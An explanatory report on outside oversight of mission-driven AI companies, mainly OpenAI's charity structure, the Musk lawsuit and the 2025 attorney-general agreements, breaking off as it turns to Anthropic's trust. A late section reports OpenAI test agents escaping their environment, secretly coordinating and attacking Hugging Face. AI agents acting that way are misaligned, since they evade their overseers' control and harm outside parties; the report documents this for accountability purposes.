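# Independent monitoring of fiduciary duty at mission-driven AI companies: proposals and precedents

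## Why some observers want an outside check on the board

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, while directors or trustees of a charity owe it to the mission set out in the founding documents. Under independent monitoring, an outside person or body that the board neither chooses nor controls checks whether the directors keep to the mission.

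The idea of an outside check has come up at AI companies because two of the largest tie themselves to a mission in unusual ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a charity at the top, the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI that could do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a trust the power to choose directors. At both companies, the people who must put the mission ahead of profit answer mainly to each other, to investors, or to a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. A number of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees think this is too little oversight, and much of the disagreement is about who can sue a director.

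### What a charity's directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an American charity have duties of care, loyalty and faithfulness to purpose. Care means informing themselves and deciding as a sensible person would. Loyalty means putting the charity's interest ahead of their own. Faithfulness to purpose, which older textbooks call obedience, means spending the charity's assets on its mission even if another use looks attractive, so a board that raised money for cancer research cannot spend it on the arts.

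Shareholders watch the directors of a business because their own money is at risk, and they can vote directors out or sue on the company's behalf. The California Attorney General (2022) argued in a brief to the state's Supreme Court that because charities have no shareholders, their directors have a greater responsibility to monitor one another and must act to stop any fraud they discover.

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to act. If the beneficiary is all of humanity, as with OpenAI, everyone has the same interest in the charity's conduct, and courts do not treat such an interest as a ground for suing. Part of the reason is practical: in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the 1964 case on which California's modern rules rest, the state's Supreme Court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.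 So the attorney general sues in the public's place.

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, as reproduced by FindLaw and current to January 2026, those with standing to sue over a breach of charitable trust are the attorney general, the charity itself, its officers, its directors, and anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets. (A reversionary interest is a right to get the property back if some condition fails.) The attorney general can also grant "relator" status to a private person, who then brings the case with the state's permission.

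Directors are the most useful people on that list because they see inside the organisation, but they are also the easiest to remove. In a 2022 brief supporting Debra Turner, a charity director who had sued her fellow directors and then lost her seat, the California Attorney General argued that if losing the seat ended the lawsuit, accused directors could vote their accuser off the board. The court agreed. According to Justia's summary of *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a director who has sued may continue the suit after leaving the board. But the director has to file while still in office. A director who is removed before filing has to ask the attorney general for relator status, a process the brief describes as time-consuming for the office.

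### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Gonzalez Rogers (2026), the judge in Musk's later lawsuit, reviewed the founding documents in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders wrote that the technology would benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it, and that the charity was not organised for private gain. By 2017 they had concluded that building AGI would take far more capital than donors would give.

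In March 2019 they responded by creating a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the charity. On the evidence before Gonzalez Rogers, that limit was "north of $250 billion". The charity moved substantially all of its intellectual property and all of its employees into the new entity.

The subsidiary's operating agreement was a contract that, at least on paper, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The charity had full control of the subsidiary through a management company it owned. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and academics, stressed that the business had taken on the charity's duty, that the charity's board ran the business, and that the attorneys general of California (where OpenAI operates) and Delaware (where it is incorporated) could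 sue that board. The attorneys general's authority therefore extended, through the board, to the people building the models.

The board tested its power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive on the ground that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The bylaws let a majority of directors do this without warning or anyone else's permission. Three days later, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, offered Altman and his colleagues a research team of their own. A share sale that valued the company at $86 billion and would have let employees cash out was in doubt. Altman was back by the 22nd, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had voted to dismiss him to stay on. A law firm later investigated Altman's conduct and concluded in March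 2024 that it "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report of the inquiry.

The directors in this episode may have been doing what a charity's directors should do when employees and investors with money at stake overpowered them within a week. Or they may have made a poor decision, explained it badly, and met the resistance it deserved. People outside the company still cannot tell which, because the reasons stayed largely private. An outside monitor might have produced an account of the facts that neither camp had written. It would not have stopped 745 people from threatening to quit, and it is hard to see what legal device would have. The rules on standing also mattered, because directors who left the board without having sued could no longer sue as directors.

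In late 2024 Altman explored removing the business from the charity's control. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that OpenAI dropped the idea on 5 May 2025 after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under conditions agreed with the two attorneys general. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft took about 27 per cent, and the Foundation got the power to appoint the directors.

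### What changes in a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding certificate names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. A director satisfies this duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few decisions fail that test. A board that delayed a product for a year on safety grounds would pass it, and a board that released the same product on schedule very probably would too.

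The beneficiaries gain no rights either, because the statute rules out any duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. It also provides that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these balancing decisions.

Only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares can sue over how the board balances its duties. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion around the time of the 2026 trial, which would put the threshold at about $17 billion. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI has been planning a stock-market flotation, which would make a mission lawsuit far easier to start because a few sympathetic investors could pool enough stock. They would still have to meet the other conditions for shareholder suits and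 then win under the lenient standard.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It doesn't have to publish the report or have a third party certify it. A company can write an outside check into its certificate of incorporation, but the law doesn't require one.

Not For Private Gain, writing to the two attorneys general in May 2025, added that no reported case had enforced a Delaware public benefit duty since the legislature created public benefit corporations more than a decade earlier. The campaigners also answered the objection that a charity which picks the directors can pick ones who care about the mission. Directors the charity appoints owe the same balancing duty as any others. If they choose profit, the charity can dismiss them, but their replacements will face the same circumstances under the same duty and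 may feel bound to choose the same way. That is a good argument about the default rules, which were all the campaigners had to go on at the time. It is weaker where a company's certificate puts the mission first, as Delaware law allows, and the October 2025 agreement did add conditions to the defaults.

### What a private lawsuit could and could not do

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left the board in February 2018, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and sued in 2024, claiming among other things that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit, open-source project into a closed, profit-seeking one. Because he was no longer a director, he had to sue as a donor, and for most of the case it was unclear whether a donor could.

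Donors generally give up control along with the money. In Fortune (2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, compared the donor to a parent who cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject Musk's claim before trial, arguing that he lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

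Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026, and her reasoning shows how limited a donor's route to court was. Before *Holt*, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. *Holt* extended the right to people with a "special interest", such as trustees, and mentioned donors only in passing. In 2005 a state appeal court let a donor sue after UCLA accepted money to endow a chair in cardiothoracic surgery and then failed to appoint anyone qualified. The harder question was which edition of the *Restatement of Trusts* (a summary of American law that courts often adopt) to follow. The second edition expressly denies standing to the settlor, the person who creates the trust, while the third expressly grants it. Gonzalez Rogers held that California courts follow the third, and that Musk qualified even though his money had passed through intermediary funds. She left for trial the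 question of whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. This is one trial judge's reading of state law, so other donors would be unwise to treat the point as settled.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be brought within three years and one for unjust enrichment within two, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counted back from the lawsuit, the cut-off dates for the three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk maintained that he had grasped the extent of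 the change only in 2023, and said he would appeal.

Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* makes this complaint on behalf of donors, who in its account often lack standing even when they have a written gift agreement. The limitation period is a particular problem because a charity can drift from its purpose over many years in small steps, none of which seems worth a lawsuit at the time. By the time the drift is obvious, it is too late to sue over the early steps.

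Musk was also poorly placed to represent the public. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and a judge or juror could hardly ignore that Musk owned a rival company. Private enforcement depends on someone having both the legal right to sue and a reason to spend the money, and people with a reason to spend that much tend to have interests of their own. California's attorney general declined to join the case in April 2025. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, had said in the interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* that a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to speak for the public. No such party was appointed before the case ended.

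Through the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained private notes from 2017 in which Brockman wrote about wanting to switch to a for-profit form. In the same weeks, he was assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive, though the jury never reached that question. The lawyers also obtained a 2022 restructuring plan, which Altman shared with Microsoft, that listed removing the nonprofit "from formal control" among its aims. The public learned of that aim years later, and only because Musk, a billionaire, sued.

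### The argument for an outside monitor, and the replies

Some observers want an outside check on the board because humanity, unlike shareholders, cannot enforce the duties that directors owe it. Defenders of the present system answer that the law long ago gave this job to the attorney general. The events of 2025 are good evidence for their view. That year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped to persuade OpenAI, one of the most valuable private companies in the world, to keep its charity in control, and they did so without filing a lawsuit.

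That happened, though, when OpenAI was planning a transaction and had good reason to want the officials' consent. Gradual change gives them no such opportunity. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, warned that under the new structure the attorneys general could still command the charity's board, but the board might lack the power to carry out their orders, because day-to-day decisions would belong to a company whose directors owe a different duty. This seems right as an account of the default law, but how far it has come true depends on the terms that the two offices later negotiated.

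A charity's board can do this monitoring itself only if its directors are able to disagree with the people they watch. In a small charity with independent-minded trustees, there is a strong case that an outside monitor would only repeat the job of a board that already owes the duty. This matches the California Attorney General's view that directors are the best-placed people to notice wrongdoing. At OpenAI, however, some people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. When the Foundation has to decide whether the company's board struck the right balance, these dual directors are reviewing their own decision. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake is more than enough to bring a lawsuit under Delaware's 2 per cent rule, but the dual directors would in effect have to vote to sue themselves. Overlap does have advantages, since a board that knew nothing of the business could not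 supervise it. But the arrangement can fail even if everyone is honest, because directors may find their own past decisions reasonable.

Large financial interests make it harder for a board to put the mission first. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* put Brockman's stake at about $30 billion. Under the old structure, Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. According to Gonzalez Rogers's order, it received rights to as much as $92 billion, with the largest of the three limits rising by 20% a year from 2025. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, testified at the trial that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm and that it had created roughly $200 billion in value for the charity. No fundraising campaign would have raised close to that much, so this is a strong argument that the charity is better off. But the mission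 concerns what happens when someone builds AGI, and a charity can grow very rich while the company it controls takes risks with that outcome, which a balance sheet would not show.

A monitor with standing access to the company would probably help most by providing information. The California Attorney General conceded in 2022 that the office cannot know a charity as intimately as its directors do and may never hear of wrongdoing. Attorneys general can investigate, but only once they suspect something. At OpenAI, the 2022 plan to remove the charity from control and the reasons for the 2023 dismissal both stayed inside the company when they would have been most useful to outsiders.

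Another concern is how much state attorneys general have to oversee. California's register listed more than 100,000 charities in January 2021. As of June 2019, registered charities had reported revenues of over $293 billion and assets of over $854 billion, and the California Attorney General told the court in a brief that the office, working alone, "cannot reasonably investigate" all the alleged wrongdoing among them. OpenAI's valuation at the time of the trial was almost equal to those combined assets, though the two figures measure different things and are seven years apart. The brief gives no count of the lawyers and auditors who do this work, so it is evidence of a shortage but does not measure it. The office was also arguing for wider private lawsuits, which gave it a reason to emphasize its limits. Frazier, who has no such reason, argues more bluntly that state attorneys general no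 longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies of this size to account.

Frazier proposes a federal charter for frontier AI companies rather than a monitor, with a single well-funded authority approving their structures, and his reasons are the best objection to a monitor. He thinks that relying on state officials already produces a patchwork of rules with uncertain enforcement, which leaves laboratories guessing and lets the largest of them risk relying on strained readings of the law. His diagnosis, if correct, is a reason to hesitate before adding another overseer. A monitor's fees would be trivial next to OpenAI's spending, though delay and the risk of leaks might matter more. Blurred responsibility is the more serious worry. Directors could point to a monitor's silence as proof that they had done their duty, and an attorney general with a hundred thousand other charities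 could decide that somebody else was handling this one.

How much weight the worry deserves depends on the monitor's powers. Dorff and Whitmer want someone "truly independent", either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts, who could enforce the priority of the mission. As a fallback, Not For Private Gain asked for an enforcement regime in the company's certificate that would be at least as independent and robust as oversight by the attorneys general. A body with that much power would share responsibility for the outcome, and its members would have to decide what "benefits all of humanity" requires in a particular case, which the charity's own directors have never found easy. A monitor who only gathers facts and passes them to the attorney general would not take over anyone's duty. This would address the problems of information and staffing but do little about a board that hears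 the facts and doesn't change course.

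## OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already act as outside monitors of a kind for OpenAI. They supervise its charity by law, and in October 2025 they allowed the company's restructuring in return for commitments, some of which give them regular contact with OpenAI's leaders. California's commitments are in a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day.

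Both attorneys general conducted long reviews before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened hers on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to turn the charity into a for-profit company. Her office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Few charities receive this much state scrutiny. OpenAI accepted it because it didn't want either office to object. After the restructuring closed, the offices had only their ordinary powers and the written promises they had secured.

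### Duties and control

Under paragraph 5 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public beneficiaries. They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. Most of this was already the law. The paragraph mainly prevents OpenAI from later arguing that the directors owed their duties to someone else.

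Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to bar directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on safety and security issues, so they may consider only the mission. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could vote to release a risky model partly because a funding round depended on it, but OpenAI Group's directors may not consider that reason. The Not For Private Gain campaigners called the requirement critical in their *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

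The scope of "safety and security" is unclear because the agreement does not define the phrase, beyond including everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. In a September update, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon. If OpenAI's lawyers read the phrase narrowly, decisions like the one on that contract return to the lenient balancing test, in which the mission is one of three interests.

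Outside safety matters, the Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry votes for directors. For safety decisions, the agreement largely resolves Dorff and Whitmer's worry that the charity's board might be unable to carry out an attorney general's orders, but the charity cannot instruct the company's directors on other matters.

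Other shareholders can also remove directors. The company's certificate allows this by a two-thirds shareholder vote, although Not For Private Gain noted that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation holds 26 per cent, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to be cast against it (if every share carries one vote), so this is unlikely, but it becomes more likely each time the company issues new shares. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control.

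The Safety and Security Committee is the strongest part of the arrangement. It belongs to the Foundation, and it can require safety measures or stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its members regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The weakness is that this clause gives Kolter no right to hear of a problem if managers keep it from the directors or don't recognise it as a problem.

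### Information, notice and enforcement

Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter, or more often as needed. OpenAI must agree on an agenda in advance and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The clause gives the state no right to inspect documents or systems, and nothing in the agreement requires OpenAI to report safety incidents. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is a gain because Delaware law does not require a public report.

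The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts. The state has no veto, so an attorney general who disliked a proposed change would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court. The list does not include purchases, however large, or safety decisions. It also doesn't mention an initial public offering, which would require notice only if it involved one of the listed changes.

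Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which is the nearest thing in the agreement to a funded monitor. These experts may only help review transactions on the 21-day list. If the office wants a specialist to examine an accident in OpenAI's laboratory, or to judge whether the Safety and Security Committee is doing its job, it must pay for one itself. This is a serious limit because the office is already short of resources.

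Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement applies only to its two parties, has no expiry date, and ends only if both consent in writing. It sets no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. The state's promise not to object depends on what OpenAI told it being accurate and complete, so an attorney general has grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI left out something important, as critics have since argued it did.

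Delaware's statement closely matches the California document. Not For Private Gain compared the two paragraph by paragraph, and the California terms with no Delaware counterpart all concern location: the headquarters must stay in California, the Foundation holds charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians, and the state gets notice of a move. Delaware also gets the meetings, the 21-day notice and the right to experts. Its attorney general has a clearer claim to speak for the beneficiaries, because Delaware law makes her their representative.

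California's extra terms show that the state has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI, which gives it a reason not to push the company too hard. The preamble emphasizes the thousands of jobs, the tax revenue and the "over a billion dollars of positive economic impact" that OpenAI brings to the state, and Bonta listed the company's promise to stay among the concessions he had won. There is no evidence that this interest softened the terms, and Bonta sued OpenAI a year later, so the concern is easy to overstate. But a monitor responsible only for the mission would not have this competing interest.

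### Where OpenAI still checks itself

When the agreement took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement calls for only one more director who serves the Foundation alone, and allows a year to find one. Not For Private Gain argued that if the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, although Altman's return within days tends to support his view.

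A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this test. Altman is the only manager on the board, so OpenAI easily meets the employment part of the test. Not For Private Gain reports that six of the Foundation's ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Such ties are common among technology directors and do not prove that anyone voted badly, but someone other than the board would be better placed to decide whether they matter.

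Dual directors must also take yearly training on what they owe each board, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This is an odd choice, because an officer of the business explains to its directors when they must put the charity first, and the Foundation could have engaged its own lawyers instead. The agreement does not require the Foundation to have separate counsel, and OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation has any.

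Several of the most important terms are in documents that the public cannot read. The committee's powers come from a written resolution that the charity's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The contract giving the committee its approval right goes to California's attorney general, but OpenAI has not published it. A third document, the Support and Services Agreement, obliges the company to lend staff, research and technology to the Foundation free of charge. If the two disagree over what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right would be powerful if that board were separate from the company's.

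The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant could bias the committee's decisions on releasing models. The concern seems fair, though the Foundation's existing stake, worth $130 billion at the time, already gave it plenty of reason to want growth.

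Microsoft obtained a stricter check for itself in the same month. Under its revised partnership with OpenAI, described in Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights would end at that point. The attorneys general did not obtain a comparable panel to verify what OpenAI told them about the mission.

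### The first year

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain named five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously. The table shows where each stood by the autumn of 2026, based on the campaigners' September update and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the year.

| What the campaigners wanted | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dual directors who take their two loyalties seriously | OpenAI had published no account of how they manage them. Two new directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July. |
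| A new, independent Foundation director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, joined the Foundation's board alone on 9 September. |
| An independent, qualified chief executive for the Foundation | The Foundation had none in September. |
| Staff and experts for the Safety and Security Committee | The campaigners found no public sign of any. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, mainly for grants and operations. |
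| Better public information | The company had issued no annual report by September, with the first due around late October. The committee's 2024 resolution and the full terms of the warrant remained private. |

Christiano's arrival brought the Foundation's board to eleven directors, two of whom do not sit on the company's board. That probably satisfies the agreement, though California's text is ambiguous. It requires that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, this could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and nobody did. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who do not sit on both boards, and the critics read California's text the same way. Nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards, so Christiano can question his colleagues and record a dissent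 but cannot outvote them.

The campaigners also assessed 20 commitments. They rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which generally meant that they saw no sign of a breach but had no way to check. They rated three as potentially noncompliant: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to resource the Foundation, and the independent majority. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaigners had opposed the restructuring, but they gave credit where they found evidence. The eight presumptions are the more important result, because after almost a year, lawyers who follow OpenAI closely could not tell whether it had kept much of the agreement. The attorneys general may know more from their meetings, but how often they meet and what they discuss are not public.

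The best evidence that the structure works came from sworn testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Kolter told the court that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions. On many others, its requests for more information had held up a release, and he had met no pushback. This partly answers Weissman, but outsiders still don't know which models Kolter meant, what worried the committee, or whether two formal requests is a high or low number for the risks it saw. At the same trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The campaigners took this as a sign that Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees the Foundation mainly as a donor, but he was answering a question about research, so the remark may not describe his view of oversight.

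The Foundation has started slowly as a donor. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The campaigners estimate that this is under 1 per cent of its stake, now worth close to $200 billion, whereas the law would require a private foundation to spend 5 per cent. The Foundation has hired experienced people to run its programmes, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for work on AI resilience.

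A much harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed on the 21st that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from OpenAI's reports, an outside investigation and the press. About 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on the 7th. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that, in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI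 realised about a week after the attack that its models were responsible.

The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, was of little use here because the harm happened during testing. Its authority to oversee "model development" and require safety measures covers testing, but only helps if someone tells the committee what is going on. Whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes is not public. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the company's investigation. I think the campaigners' most persuasive criticism is that a handful of part-time directors with no known staff would struggle to supervise this kind of work even with full information.

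OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The framework called for an update before any model reached a "critical" level of capability. When OpenAI declared on 1 September that its model Astra had reached that level in cyber operations, it had not yet written the update. In August it had paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised new safeguards. The campaigners credited OpenAI with recognising the problem but objected that it was revising its rules after an accident, when the rules were meant to prevent accidents.

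### The critics' report card and the Cerebras contract

*OpenAI Report Card* appeared about a year after the agreement and is much harsher. It appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. It quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as "our" own, and the quoted words closely match the coalition's letter of that month, which Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarised. The coalition's letter asked Bonta to revisit the deal and order an independent valuation of the charity's assets.

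The report card correctly says that Christiano's appointment met the minimum and left the boards almost identical, but it is wrong that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee. The relevant paragraph requires the company to give the Foundation what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and does not name the committee. The report card also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own fuller account spreads the closures over roughly two years, back to 2024.

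The charge that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission is partly right. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reported that the word was missing from the mission statement on the charity's 2024 tax form, which became public in November 2025. But the agreement ties the mission to the wording in the charity's certificate of incorporation and keeps that wording in place. Delaware's announcement described the mission as including the technology's "safe development and distribution". The change on the tax form may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it does not alter the directors' legal duties.

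The most serious allegation concerns the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement, so around the end of December 2025, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman and D'Angelo are dual directors, and Brockman sits on neither board. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about the contract in late May 2026. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras listed all three men on its website as investors, along with Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Cerebras's filing to go public had revealed the ties.

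The coalition argued that the stakes triggered both OpenAI's own disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which governs self-dealing by charity directors. Broadly, a charity can defend such a deal by showing that it was fair and that the directors with no interest in it approved it with full knowledge of the facts. Section 5233 may not apply, however, because it was written for California nonprofits, while OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation and the chips are for its for-profit business. Even then, the directors would still owe a duty of loyalty.

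The most important questions are whether Altman and D'Angelo took part in the decision and whether the other directors knew of their stakes. Russell's article doesn't include OpenAI's account of either point, and Not For Private Gain found that the company had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI may have handled the conflict properly. The board's minutes would probably settle the question, and the coalition asked Bonta to compel OpenAI to produce documents. Because a $20 billion purchase is not on the 21-day list, the agreement did not require that he be notified of the contract or let him charge the Foundation for an expert to examine it.

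### California's lawsuit

Bonta promised in October 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In early September 2026 Bonta opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report.

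On 16 November the California Attorney General sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that they were under control. It describes the attack as the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, and added that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested these allegations.

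The complaint is also the best evidence so far of how well the agreement keeps the state informed. Bonta's office says it had to issue subpoenas, and that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, a year of promised meetings and "timely information" did not get the state a full list of incidents. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed or faced reports of similar incidents that summer, though the campaigners judged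 OpenAI's the most serious.

Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses in general, so he could have brought much the same claims against a laboratory not controlled by a charity. The court will consider whether OpenAI misled or endangered the public, and it can do so without deciding whether the directors put the mission first on safety, as paragraph 8 requires. Bonta wants an order making the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

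He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, but it might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Anything the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is responsible for protecting. The complaint names no individual director as a defendant.

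## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation and has never been a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". To hold the directors to that purpose, the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors. Anthropic designed the trust and picked the first trustees, so the trust did not begin as a fully independent monitor, though the trustees now choose their own successors.

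### How the trust works

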